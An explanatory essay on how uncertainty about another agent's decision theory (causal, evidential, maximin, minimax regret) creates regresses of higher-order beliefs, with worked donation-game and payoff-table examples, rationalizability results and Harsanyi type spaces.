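# Uncertainty about which decision theory others use: the regress of beliefs and what it means for cooperation

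## How does doubt about another agent's decision theory start a regress?

A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs, values and available options and picks out the options the agent may rationally choose. Philosophers still disagree about which rule is correct. The two best-known candidates, causal and evidential decision theory, give the same answer for most everyday choices but differ on some choices that involve a second agent whose reasoning resembles one's own.

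Because of that disagreement, Alice may not know which decision theory Bob follows, and so may be unable to predict what he will do. Bob may be just as unsure about Alice, and his choice may depend on which theory he thinks she follows. So Alice needs a belief about Bob's theory, then a belief about what he thinks her theory is, then a belief about what he thinks she believes about his. This sequence has no obvious end. Philosophers use the word "regress" for an endless sequence in which each answer raises another question of the same kind.

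### The donation game

Even a game as simple as the donation game can produce the regress. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) defines it as a game in which each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A player who pays cooperates, and one who doesn't defects. The game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each does better by defecting whatever the other does.

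Let b be 3 and c be 1. Alice and Bob choose in separate rooms, cannot communicate and will never play again. Four outcomes are possible:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | Alice 2, Bob 2 | Alice −1, Bob 3 |
| **Alice defects** | Alice 3, Bob −1 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

Causal decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes they are expected to cause. Nothing Alice does in her room affects Bob in his, so a causal Alice treats the probability that he cooperates as a fixed number, r. Her expected utility is 3r − 1 if she cooperates and 3r if she defects, so cooperating loses her 1 whatever r is. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) uses a causal diagram to show that defecting is better in the prisoner's dilemma in general, regardless of the opponent's probabilities. A causal Alice can therefore choose what to do in this game without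 any opinion about Bob.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the outcomes to expect given that the agent chooses them. An evidential Alice needs two probabilities. Let p be the probability that Bob cooperates given that she cooperates, and q the probability that he cooperates given that she defects. Her expected utilities are 3p − 1 for cooperating and 3q for defecting, so she cooperates when p − q is greater than 1/3. For any benefit and cost the condition is

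$$P(\text{other cooperates} \mid \text{I cooperate}) - P(\text{other cooperates} \mid \text{I defect}) > \frac{c}{b}.$$

*What if Alice is uncertain whether she and Bob are decision-entangled?*, a companion note to a forum post about cooperation, sets up the same kind of calculation for a prisoner's dilemma with arbitrary payoffs. In that game, the sizes of p and q can matter as well as the gap between them. In the donation game, only the gap matters, because Bob's cooperation is worth b to Alice whether or not she cooperates. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, she expects 1.7 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, so she cooperates. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.6, Bob will probably cooperate either way, but she expects 1.4 from cooperating and 1.8 from defecting, so she defects.

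When evaluating Alice's options, an evidential theorist lets the probability of Bob's act vary with hers even if she has no influence on him. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the reasoning with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She lists two possible states, "will pass" and "won't pass", notices that not studying is more fun in each, and concludes that she should not study. Causal and evidential theorists agree that she is wrong to treat passing as independent of studying, since studying causes passing. They disagree about cases in which the act is evidence about the state but does not cause it. Bob's choice is such a state if he and Alice think alike. An evidential theorist holds that Alice would repeat the student's mistake by ignoring the connection, while a causal theorist holds that a connection she cannot use to change anything gives her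 no reason to make a sacrifice.

The dispute is unresolved. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that defecting is correct when two players know little about each other's decision process, including whether the other follows causal or evidential theory. If that is right, a fully rational Alice has no use for beliefs about Bob's theory in this game. But the regress can start even if evidential theory is wrong, as long as some agents follow it and others cannot be sure which ones do.

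### Beliefs about beliefs about decision theories

An evidential Alice needs values for p and q. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms* points out that evidential theory yields no decision here without explicit probabilities over the possible common causes of the two players' choices, such as both having learned decision theory at college or having had the same briefing before the game. The most important common cause is a shared way of reasoning, so p and q depend on Bob's decision theory. If Bob is a causal reasoner, he defects whatever Alice does, so p and q are both 0 and she should defect. If he is an evidential reasoner who thinks much as she does, her cooperation is some evidence that he will cooperate too.

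Suppose, as an invented example, that Bob is either causal or evidential. If he is evidential, he chooses exactly as an evidential Alice does when he has sufficient reason to cooperate, and he defects when he doesn't. Alice is evidential and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Bob is too. If she assumes that an evidential Bob has sufficient reason to cooperate, then p is 0.6 and q is 0. She expects 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so she cooperates. In ordinary words, she believes that Bob is probably an evidential reasoner. This is a first-order belief because it concerns the other agent's decision theory. Beliefs about the other agent's acts are also first-order.

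But Bob is making the same calculation about Alice. Suppose she is sure that he assigns a probability of only 0.2 to her being an evidential reasoner. Then he expects 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 from cooperating, so he defects whether or not he is an evidential reasoner himself. Alice can work this out, so her p drops to 0 and she defects, although she still thinks that Bob is probably an evidential reasoner. Her choice changed because of a second-order belief (a belief about the other agent's first-order beliefs), namely that Bob thinks she is probably a causal reasoner.

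Cooperation can still fail after that belief is corrected. Alice now thinks that Bob is probably evidential and that he thinks the same of her, but she also believes that he expects her to assign only a 0.2 probability to his being evidential. Bob will then predict that Alice will defect even if she is evidential, so he has no reason to cooperate, and both defect. The cause is Alice's third-order belief: "Bob thinks that I think that he is probably a causal reasoner."

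The same argument works at the fourth order and at every order after it. A sufficiently confident doubt at any order undoes the cooperation that lower-order beliefs would otherwise support, and favourable beliefs up to one order do not rule out a doubt at the next. The example relies on strong assumptions, above all that Alice is *sure* what Bob believes. If she gave a probability of 0.1 to his holding the damaging second-order opinion of her (the 0.2), her p would fall only from 0.6 to 0.54, and she would still cooperate. A higher-order doubt therefore does not always change Alice's choice, but the example shows that she cannot base that choice on her opinion of Bob's theory alone.

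This kind of reasoning is older than the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory. The economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an early example in his 1928 dissertation on economic forecasting, in which Sherlock Holmes flees from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will try to catch him at the terminus. Holmes should foresee this and get off at an intermediate station. Moriarty should foresee that, which gives Holmes a reason to ride on to Dover after all, and the reversals never stop. Each man is only trying to predict what the other will do, and neither doubts the other's decision theory. Because Moriarty wants to meet Holmes and Holmes wants to escape, every extra step of foresight reverses the answer. In the donation game, by contrast, an extra step changes nothing unless it introduces a new doubt, and a doubt pushes both players towards defection.

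Scientific American's *Game Theory vs. Ordinary Decision Theory*, a sidebar signed K.B., illustrates this regress with a folk tale. A hat seller recovers his stolen hats from a troop of monkeys by throwing down his own hat, which the monkeys copy. Half a century later his grandson tries the same trick, and a monkey takes the last hat, slaps him and says, "You think only you have a grandfather?" In ordinary decision theory, an agent chooses against a world that is not trying to work the agent out. In game theory, what is rational for one player may depend on what is rational for the other. K.B. writes that game theorists usually handle the resulting regress by assuming that the players' rationality is common knowledge, but suspects that this assumption, which they rarely state, is unsound.

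### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows *that*, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class waiting for its instructor, Peter. Every student has privately learned that Peter will be late, so this is mutual knowledge, but each student may believe that nobody else has heard. Then one student says aloud that Peter has told her he will be late. The students learn nothing new about Peter, but each now knows that the others know, knows that the others know that she knows, and so on.

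Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defined an event as common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, the first knows that the second knows that the first knows it, and so on. The definition is exact, but it leaves open how people with finite minds could meet it.

The philosopher David Lewis had offered an answer in his 1969 book *Convention*. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, reproduces his definition, which has three clauses. Something is common knowledge in a group if some state of affairs A holds such that

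- everyone in the group has reason to believe that A holds;
- A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds;
- A indicates to everyone the thing in question.

Here, A "indicates" something to a person if having reason to believe that A holds would thereby give her reason to believe that thing. In the classroom, A is the spoken remark. It gives each student who hears it reason to believe that Peter will be late, and she can tell from the situation that the others heard it too. If she also has reason to believe that they share her standards of inference and background information, she can conclude that the remark gives them the same reason, and that they can conclude as much about her. Three finite clauses and that added premise generate the whole chain. It is a chain of *reasons* to believe, which nobody has to think through. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge"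 unfortunate, since nothing in the definition guarantees that the thing is known or even true.

The example of Peter's lateness also works with decision theories. If Alice and Bob each receive a private letter stating truthfully that both of them are evidential reasoners, the fact is mutual knowledge and their first-order doubts are gone. But Alice doesn't know whether Bob got a letter, so every doubt from the second order upwards can remain. If someone they both trust announces the fact while they sit side by side, the doubts disappear at every order at once.

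Some games require only part of the chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a problem from David Hume in which two farmers, here Fiona and Alan, would each profit from the other's help at harvest, and Fiona must help first. She declines because she knows that Alan is rational and that he knows the payoffs, so he will have no motive to repay her. Her argument requires hardly any beliefs about beliefs. In the Centipede, a game with four possible moves in turn, Alan's parallel argument for stopping at once requires him to know that Fiona knows that he knows that she is rational. The number of orders of belief grows with the number of moves, but it stays finite because the players reason backwards from a last move. Alice and Bob choose simultaneously, so they have no last move to start from, and the structure of their game sets no limit on how deep a relevant doubt can lie.

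### Choices that depend on each other

Even if Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's decision theories, they can still face a different kind of regress. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in 2009 in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post about problems he could not solve. The post is named after his own decision theory, which he had not yet written up. Agents who follow this theory can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma when they expect the other agent's choice to match theirs.

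Yudkowsky considers an opponent who can accurately predict one's decision. If Bob is such an opponent, Alice should not cooperate merely because she predicts that he will. If he will cooperate regardless, she gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. She should cooperate only if Bob will cooperate when he predicts that she will and defect when he predicts that she won't. Bob wants the same assurance about her. But to know whether Alice's cooperation depends on his in this way, he must know whether his depends on hers in the same way, which is what he is trying to settle.

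The regress of beliefs consists of separate facts about what each agent thinks, which an agent could in principle learn. But when Alice's policy depends on Bob's and his depends on hers, no further fact about the other's beliefs would help, because neither policy is settled until the other is. Yudkowsky writes that his theory works only where the other party's behaviour depends solely on the agent's own choice in that case, which rules out Alice and Bob's situation. He uses two standard puzzles to show where the condition holds. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor rewards an agent if it predicts that the agent will take only one of two boxes. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him $100 in town.

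In the prisoner's dilemma, he claims, symmetry cuts the regress short. Alice and Bob face the same options and payoffs and reason in the same way, so each can expect the other to choose the same act. This rules out the two unequal outcomes and leaves 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, so they cooperate. (Choosing on the assumption that agents who reason alike will choose alike is called superrationality.) A reply below the post explains that if one can prove that two computations have the same output because their structures match, the unresolved regress in each does not matter.

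One commenter objected that identical strategies need not produce identical acts, because a strategy can involve chance. That is true but matters little in the donation game. If both players cooperate with the same probability x, each expects 3x − x = 2x, which is highest when x is 1, so players who match have no reason to randomize. Another commenter doubted that "X is like me" supports "whatever I decide, X will decide also" without a proof of likeness that no human being could supply. This objection is more serious, but an evidential reasoner does not need proof. If Alice thinks that Bob's act mirrors hers with probability s and is otherwise unrelated to it, the gap between p and q is s, and with these payoffs any s above 1/3 is enough for her to cooperate.

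Yudkowsky's set-up is also limited because it assumes that the two cooperators have common knowledge that both follow timeless decision theory, and that each knows the other is in a similar epistemic state. Symmetry therefore ends the regress of conditional choices for agents who already have no regress of beliefs to resolve. If Alice is unsure what kind of reasoner Bob is, she is equally unsure whether the situation is symmetric.

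Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no general solution for problems that aren't symmetric. He asked about many agents with different options, each of which wants its decision to depend on how the others' decisions depend on its own. The difficulty arises even with two agents. If Alice has two options and Bob has three different ones, it is unclear which of his acts would count as "the same" as hers. Agents that can read each other's code might have another way to solve the problem, but the argument from symmetry doesn't help them.

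Doubt about one's *own* decision theory can start a third regress, which doesn't require another agent. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, describes an altruist who is unsure whether to follow causal or evidential decision theory. Such an agent needs a rule for acting under that doubt, but may come to doubt the rule as well, and can go on doubting in this way.

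## When does the other agent's decision theory change what I should do?

The other agent's decision theory sometimes makes no difference. In the donation game, a causal reasoner does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so defecting is strictly dominant for her. If an agent has a strictly dominant act and her decision rule always picks it, she can choose without beliefs about the other agent, so the regress never starts.

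If only Bob has a strictly dominant act, Alice's best choice may depend on his, but she only has to believe that his rule picks dominant acts. Many otherwise different rules do, and she doesn't need to know which of them he follows. Evidential decision theory is an exception when the agents' acts are correlated, as the donation game showed. Bob's decision theory starts to matter when dominance leaves several of his acts open and different rules pick different ones.

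### Three rules in one game

*Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti, 2023) illustrates this with a game in which Ida chooses among the acts u, m, c and d, and Joe chooses between l and r. Here c names an act and no longer stands for a cost. Ida's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Joe: l | Joe: r |
|---|---|---|
| **Ida: u** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ida: m** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Ida: c** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
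| **Ida: d** | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |

Neither player has a strictly dominant act. Ida does best with u if Joe chooses l and with c if he chooses r. Joe gets 1 more from l than from r if Ida chooses u, m or c, and 1 less if she chooses d.

Galeazzi and Marti compare three decision rules. An expected-utility maximizer has one probability distribution over the other player's acts and picks the act with the highest expected utility. The other two rules are for agents who cannot settle on one distribution and have a set of them instead. An agent who follows maximin expected utility picks the act whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. An act's regret is how much less utility it yields than the best available act would have yielded against the same choice by the other player. An agent who follows minimax regret picks the act whose largest expected regret over the set is smallest.

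All three rules pick the same acts if the set contains a single distribution, so they can disagree only when Ida's opinion of Joe is imprecise. Let x be the probability that Joe chooses r. The table gives Ida's expected utility and expected regret for each x, and the worst value of each if she is completely ignorant and x could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Act | Expected utility | Lowest expected utility | Expected regret | Largest expected regret |
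|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 5 − 5x | 0 | 3x | 3 |
| m | 3 − 3x | 0 | 2 + x | 3 |
| c | 1 + 2x | 1 | 4 − 4x | 4 |
| d | 1 + x | 1 | 4 − 3x | 4 |

If Ida maximizes expected utility, she prefers u when x is below 4/7 and c when x is above 4/7. She never chooses m or d, because at every x either u or c has a higher expected utility.

If Ida uses maximin and is completely ignorant, she is indifferent between c and d, because both guarantee her 1. So she may now choose d, but it is among her best acts only if her set includes x = 0 and some x of at least 4/5, and even then it ties with c. She still never chooses m.

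Under minimax regret, the two doubtful acts switch status. If Ida is completely ignorant, she is indifferent between u and m because each has a largest regret of 3. She never chooses d, because its largest regret is never below that of c, and when the two are equal, both are 4, which is higher than the largest regret of u or m.

### What remains when everyone expects the rule

An act is rationalizable under a decision theory if an agent who follows that theory could choose it when the players have a common belief that everyone follows the theory. Common belief means that everyone believes this, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. Unlike common knowledge, it may be false. We can find the rationalizable acts by repeatedly removing acts that no belief about the remaining acts could justify.

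If both players maximize expected utility, this takes three steps:

1. Ida will not choose m or d, whatever she believes about Joe.
2. Joe works this out. The only advantage of r was against d, so he will choose l.
3. Ida works that out too. Against l she gets 5 from u and 1 from c, so she chooses u.

Only the pair (u, l) remains. If both players minimize their largest regret, they reach the same pair by slightly different reasoning. Ida's first step removes only d, so m remains. With d gone, Joe's regret for r is 1 against each of u, m and c, while his regret for l is 0, so he chooses l. Once Ida is sure of that, her regret is 0 for u, 2 for m and 4 for c, so she chooses u.

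With maximin expected utility, the process stops almost at once. Ida rules out m but not d, so Joe can still choose r if he is confident that she will choose d. Because r is still possible, Ida can still have the wide uncertainty that justifies d. Galeazzi and Marti conclude that all six combinations of u, c or d with l or r are rationalizable.

The players need not follow the same rule. *Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2007) analyses common belief among players who each choose acts by their own criterion. In Ida and Joe's game, r is a possible choice for Joe if and only if d remains, whichever of the three rules he follows. The set of rationalizable acts therefore depends on Ida's rule but not on Joe's.

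Joe's decision rule can still matter to Ida if she has certain beliefs about him. In one of Galeazzi and Marti's examples, Ida minimizes regret and thinks the probability of r is between 0.25 and 1. Joe may be a maximin reasoner with no idea what she will do, in which case he picks l, or an expected-utility maximizer who is indifferent between l and r. Given that range, Ida is indifferent between u, m and c, because each has a maximum regret of 3. If she learned that Joe was the maximin reasoner, she would expect l and choose u.

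### What Joe thinks Ida's rule is

The same game shows how Ida's choice can depend on a second-order belief. Suppose that Ida and Joe both maximize expected utility and that Ida knows this about Joe. She chooses c only if she gives r a probability of more than 4/7. Joe chooses r only if he gives d a probability of more than 1/2. He knows that, of the three rules, only maximin could lead Ida to choose d, since expected-utility maximizers and regret minimizers never do. Ida must therefore consider which rule Joe thinks she uses, even though she knows his.

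For example, suppose Joe gives a probability of 0.9 to Ida being a completely ignorant maximin reasoner, who is indifferent between c and d, and thinks she would then choose d with probability 0.6. He gives d a total probability of 0.54 and chooses r. If Ida thinks there is a 0.6 probability that he has this opinion of her, and that otherwise he will choose l, she expects 2.2 from c and 2 from u, so she chooses c. If the only change is that she lowers this 0.6 probability to 0.5, she expects 2 from c and 2.5 from u, so she chooses u.

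If Joe really has this opinion, Ida and Joe end up at (c, r), where she gets 3 and he gets 0. With common knowledge that both maximize expected utility, they would have gotten 5 and 1. His mistake about her decision theory leaves them both worse off, even though she anticipates it.

The example depends, however, on how Ida breaks the tie. If Joe expects a maximin Ida to toss a fair coin, he can never assign d a probability above 1/2, however sure he is that she uses maximin. Ida also has a good reason to choose c, which gives her the same payoff as d against l and a higher one against r. If Joe expects her to notice that, he will not expect d at all, and the effect disappears.

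An earlier paper, Larry Epstein's *Preference, Rationalizability and Equilibrium* (1997), considers a game without this weakness. One player has a safe middle act, M, that is never the best act against a known choice by the other player. The numbers below give one simple version of such a game, with Ida and Joe as the players.

| | Joe: L | Joe: R |
|---|---|---|
| **Ida: T** | 0.5, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Ida: M** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
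| **Ida: B** | 2, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

An expected-utility Ida never chooses M, which is worth 1 to her, because T or B is worth at least 1.25 however likely she thinks L and R are. If this is common knowledge, Joe chooses R and she chooses T. But a completely ignorant maximin Ida strictly prefers M, because it guarantees her 1 while T and B guarantee only 0.5. If Joe expects M, he chooses L, and an expected-utility Ida who foresees this chooses B. So even without a tie, she should choose T if she thinks Joe knows she maximizes expected utility, and B if she is confident that he mistakes her for a maximin reasoner.

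Both games depend on Ida being unable or unwilling to randomize. A fair coin toss between T and B gives her an expected 1.25 against either of Joe's acts, which beats M. In Galeazzi and Marti's game, choosing u with probability 2/7 and c with probability 5/7 guarantees an expected 15/7, or about 2.14, which is more than the 1 that d guarantees. Epstein reports a more general result by the economist Peter Klibanoff that if players may randomize, the acts that survive under maximin expected utility are the ones that survive the standard elimination of dominated acts. In both games, maximin would then leave the same single pair as expected utility.

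Epstein still excludes randomization. He cites the common view that people do not toss coins to make decisions, and argues that an agent who dislikes uncertainty need not gain from a coin. Ida may think of the toss as settled first, after which she faces either u, with a worst case of 0, or c, with a worst case of 1. The mixture of u and c is then worth 5/7 to her, less than the 1 she can guarantee with c alone. Whether maximin and expected utility differ in these games therefore depends on how a maximin reasoner evaluates her own coin tosses, which her decision rule for ordinary acts does not settle.

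### Conditions for the general result

The games above assumed that striking out acts round by round on a payoff table leaves the acts that agents could choose if they had common belief in the rule. For expected utility, this is an established theorem. According to *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2009), which credits Tan and Werlang, an act is rationalizable exactly when someone can play it in a situation where rationality is common knowledge.

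Epstein extends the theorem to other rules. He starts from a class of admissible preferences for each player, such as all those that fit maximin expected utility. Let $R_i^0$ and $R_j^0$ contain all the acts of players i and j. Each later round keeps

$$R_i^n = \{a_i : a_i \text{ is a best response for some admissible preference that ignores acts outside } R_j^{n-1}\},$$

and the same for j. In a finite game the process stops after finitely many rounds and always leaves each player at least one act. Epstein proves that what it leaves is exactly what the players can choose when both are rational, both have preferences in the admissible classes, and all this is common knowledge.

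Because the theorem concerns classes of preferences, it also applies in some cases where players are unsure which rule the other follows. Expected utility is the special case of maximin in which the set of distributions has one member. The six combinations that survive under maximin in Galeazzi and Marti's game are therefore also the ones that survive if everyone knows only that each player uses one of these two rules. Common knowledge of the range of possible rules is enough to run the procedure, though the doubt makes the prediction less definite.

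The theorem requires a finite game whose payoffs are common knowledge. Each player's preferences must be complete and transitive, so that she can rank any two acts and her rankings never form a cycle. The classes of admissible preferences must also be consistent with each other as the description of the situation becomes more detailed. For instance, a preference that is admissible when Ida considers Joe's acts and beliefs together must remain admissible when she considers his acts alone. The theorem also uses "knowledge" in a strong sense, in which a player who knows that the other is rational gives no weight at all to acts that would be irrational for him. Epstein concedes that this can produce counterintuitive or inaccurate predictions. In Galeazzi and Marti's game, giving such acts a little weight would not change Ida's choice if she maximizes expected utility, since she stays with u until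 the probability of r passes 4/7.

Another limitation matters more for the donation game. Epstein, like Galeazzi and Marti, assumes that a player's beliefs about the other player's choice stay the same whichever act she is considering. If an evidential reasoner treats her own act as evidence about the other player's, her beliefs change with the act she considers, so their results do not directly apply to her.

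Minimax regret also falls outside Epstein's theorem, because its ranking of acts depends on which other acts are available. In the earlier example, Ida thinks that x is between 0.25 and 1 and is indifferent between u, m and c. If u becomes unavailable, the best she could have had against l falls from 5 to 3. Her largest regret is then 3 for m, 1.75 for d and 1.5 for c, so she chooses only c. Removing u breaks the tie between m and c, which could not happen if her ranking of acts were fixed. Galeazzi and Marti therefore describe agents by what they would choose from each set of options, and build their general account of higher-order beliefs from these choices.

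The economist Michael Trost proves in *On the equivalence between iterated application of choice rules and common belief* (2019) that elimination and common belief coincide for choice rules that meet a technical regularity condition and four substantial ones: reflexivity, monotonicity, Aizerman's property and the independence of payoff equivalent conditions. He also shows that the result fails if any of the four is left out. According to the working-paper version (Trost 2014), earlier proofs covered only particular rules and kinds of game.

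Two of the four closely resemble properties used in Epstein's proof. Monotonicity usually means that if an agent would reject an act when all of the other agent's acts are possible, she would still reject it after some of those acts are ruled out. Aizerman's property usually means that removing options an agent would reject never leads her to choose another option she would have rejected. Epstein uses facts of this kind to show that the order of eliminating acts does not affect the result. In *An Epistemic Rationale for Order-Independence*, Trost finds that, under fairly general conditions, a procedure gives the same result in any order if and only if common belief in the rule explains that result.

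The rule in *Iterated Regret Minimization* (2008) looks much like minimax regret but breaks the link. It also removes acts with too much regret, but in each round it treats every remaining act of the other player as possible. When Joe may choose l or r, Ida's largest regret is 3 for u and m and 4 for c and d, so the first round removes c, although c is her best act if Joe chooses r. That violates monotonicity. It also conflicts with common knowledge, under which an agent ignores from the start any act she knows the other will not choose. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) therefore treats iterated regret minimization as an exception to the usual characterization. In Galeazzi and Marti's version, Ida may have any set of distributions, including one that is certain of r, so c survives the first round and is removed only once Joe has ruled out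 r. Two agents can therefore agree that they both "minimize regret" but mean rules that relate differently to common belief.

Epstein's broadest class of preferences gives a test for when the other agent's decision theory can be ignored. The class requires only that a player prefer one act to another if it pays more against everything the other player might do. Epstein shows that the right procedure for this class is to repeatedly remove only those acts that pay strictly less than some other single act in every case. In Galeazzi and Marti's game this removes nothing, because u pays no more than m against r, and c pays no more than d against l. All eight combinations survive, so a player who knows only that the other respects dominance cannot rule any of them out.

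In other games the same procedure leaves one act for each player. Every narrower class of rules must then lead to those acts, so it doesn't matter which rule in the class each player follows. Changing one number would make this true of Galeazzi and Marti's game. If Joe got 1 instead of 3 for choosing r against d, l would give him a higher payoff than r against all four of Ida's acts. He would choose l without considering what she might do, and she would choose u as long as she believed that he respects dominance.

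## Can beliefs of every order be described at once?

When dominance doesn't determine what Bob will do, Alice may need beliefs of every order about decision theories, and she could never finish writing these out one order at a time. The economist John Harsanyi met the same difficulty in the 1960s while studying players who don't know each other's payoffs. He called it the "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" (quoted in Pintér 2018, *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*), and he found a way to represent the whole regress in a finite table.

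### Types

Harsanyi gave each player a list of possible types. A type stands for a complete state of mind. Alice knows her own type but not Bob's, so each of her types comes with a probability distribution over Bob's types, and each of his comes with one over hers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives a definition in which the distribution also covers the other player's acts. For two players i and j it amounts to a function

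$$\lambda_i : T_i \to \Delta(A_j \times T_j),$$

where $T_i$ is the list of i's types, $A_j$ is the set of j's acts, and $\Delta(X)$ is the set of all probability distributions on X.

In the following invented example, each player has two possible types. A type specifies the player's decision theory and their beliefs about the other player's type. We leave acts aside for now.

| Type | Probability that the other player is evidential | Probability that the other player is causal |
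|---|---|---|
| Evidential Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal Alice | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Evidential Bob | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Causal Bob | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose Alice is in fact evidential. Her beliefs of each order follow from the table:

- **First order.** She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that Bob is evidential.
- **Second order.** She gives 0.6 to his being an evidential reasoner who thinks she is evidential with probability 0.7, and 0.4 to his being a causal reasoner who thinks so with probability 0.2.
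- **Third order.** If Bob is evidential, he gives 0.7 to her being an evidential reasoner who puts 0.6 on his being evidential, and 0.3 to her being a causal reasoner who puts 0.3 on it. If he is causal, he gives these same two possibilities 0.2 and 0.8. She still thinks he is evidential with probability 0.6.

The fourth order needs no new numbers, because each belief just listed belongs to a type that already has a row. The same is true of every later order, so the four rows describe beliefs of every order.

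The table also lets Alice reach a decision in a finite number of steps. In the donation game with the same payoffs as before, we again assume that causal players defect and that two evidential players make the same choice if both have sufficient reason to cooperate. If both evidential types plan to cooperate, evidential Alice expects 0.8 from cooperating, as she did earlier, and evidential Bob expects 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1. Each expects 0 from defecting, so neither has a reason to abandon the plan. These two calculations are enough because doubts at any higher order are still about the same four types.

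A small table describes some hierarchies of belief completely by excluding nearly all the others. Nobody in the example, at any order, allows for an evidential Alice who thinks Bob is probably causal, because no row describes her. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a starker case, in which Ann has one type and Bob has two. One of Bob's types is certain that Ann will choose a particular act, and the other gives it a probability of 0.75. The two types disagree about what she will do, but both are certain what she believes, because the model gives her only one set of beliefs. Whether a type space could include every hierarchy is a harder question.

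### Coherent hierarchies

To answer it, we can start from the beliefs and look for the types. Let S contain the basic facts the players are unsure about, such as each other's decision theories. Alice's first-order belief is a probability distribution over S. Her second-order belief is a distribution over combinations of a basic fact and a first-order belief of Bob's. In general, the beliefs of each order concern a larger space built from the one before:

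$$X^1 = S, \qquad X^{n+1} = X^n \times \Delta(X^n),$$

and her belief of order n, written $\delta^n$, is a member of $\Delta(X^n)$.

These beliefs overlap. Evidential Alice's second-order belief puts 0.6 on Bob's being an evidential reasoner with a certain opinion of her. If we ignore his opinion, what remains is a 0.6 probability that he is evidential, which must agree with her first-order belief. A hierarchy is coherent if this works at every order:

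$$\operatorname{marg}_{X^n}\,\delta^{n+1} = \delta^n.$$

Here "marg" means the distribution left after ignoring the newest level. If Alice's first-order belief had assigned probability 0.5 to Bob using evidential decision theory, her hierarchy would be incoherent.

Every type generates a coherent hierarchy of beliefs. De Vito (2022), in *Invariance and hierarchy-equivalence*, shows how to derive the hierarchy for a richer kind of belief, in which a player has a list of probability distributions and uses the later ones to break ties left by the earlier ones. The first-order belief comes from ignoring the other players' types, and each further order comes from replacing their types with the beliefs already derived for them.

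The converse is the substantial result. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir (1985) and Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1993) each collected all the coherent hierarchies of their setting into one space and showed that this space is itself a type space. (The players must also take each other's hierarchies to be coherent, at every order.) With two players, the result has the form

$$T_i \simeq \Delta(S \times T_j),$$

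where ≃ means that the members of the two sides correspond one to one. To specify Alice's beliefs of every order is therefore the same as to specify a single probability distribution over the basic facts and Bob's complete hierarchies. Once all the finite orders are in place, there is nothing left for another one to add.

Both proofs rest on assumptions about S. According to Pintér, Mertens and Zamir required a compact space, and Brandenburger and Dekel a Polish space, a class that includes the real line. A finite list of acts or decision theories satisfies both conditions. Without such conditions, a coherent hierarchy may correspond to no type, and Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet gave an example in 1999. Pintér proves without such conditions that every hierarchy is a type, but uses a definition of "hierarchy" that excludes their example.

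In these constructions the names of the types carry no information. De Vito compares two structures for the same game, one in which Bob has a single type and one in which he has two types with identical beliefs. Both generate the same hierarchies, and De Vito proves that structures with the same hierarchies allow exactly the same behaviour under the conditions of rationality he studies. This is a problem for using types to represent decision theories, because the hierarchy will not distinguish a causal Bob from an evidential Bob with the same beliefs unless decision theories are among the basic facts in S.

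### Why probabilities are not enough

Adding decision theories to S, as the table for Alice and Bob did, is consistent with Harsanyi's method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the formalism doesn't require all players to maximize expected utility, although this is conventionally assumed. But a label for the decision theory only helps if the agent's beliefs are probabilities.

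A completely ignorant maximin reasoner may choose Ida's act d, but an expected-utility maximizer never does. If Joe described a maximin Ida by a single probability distribution and the label "maximin", he would conclude that she never chooses d, because the two rules agree when there is only one distribution. Her uncertainty is a *set* of distributions, which a hierarchy of single distributions cannot represent.

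Joe could use a hierarchy of sets instead, but the next decision rule might need beliefs of yet another form. Larry Epstein and Tan Wang avoided this problem in 1996 by building hierarchies of preferences. They used Savage acts, named after the statistician Leonard Savage, which assign an outcome to every possible state of affairs. Thinking of them as bets is easiest and avoids confusion with the acts in the game.

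Preferences among bets can reveal a decision rule as well as beliefs. In one example, Ida chooses among a sure 1, a bet that pays 3 if Joe chooses l, and a bet that pays 3 if he chooses r, all measured in utility. Each bet pays nothing otherwise. If she maximizes expected utility, at least one of the bets is worth 1.5 or more to her, whatever she believes about Joe, so she won't choose the sure 1. If she uses maximin and knows nothing about what Joe will choose, she will take the sure 1, because either bet might pay nothing. Joe can describe either kind of Ida by her preferences, without deciding in advance whether they reflect probabilities.

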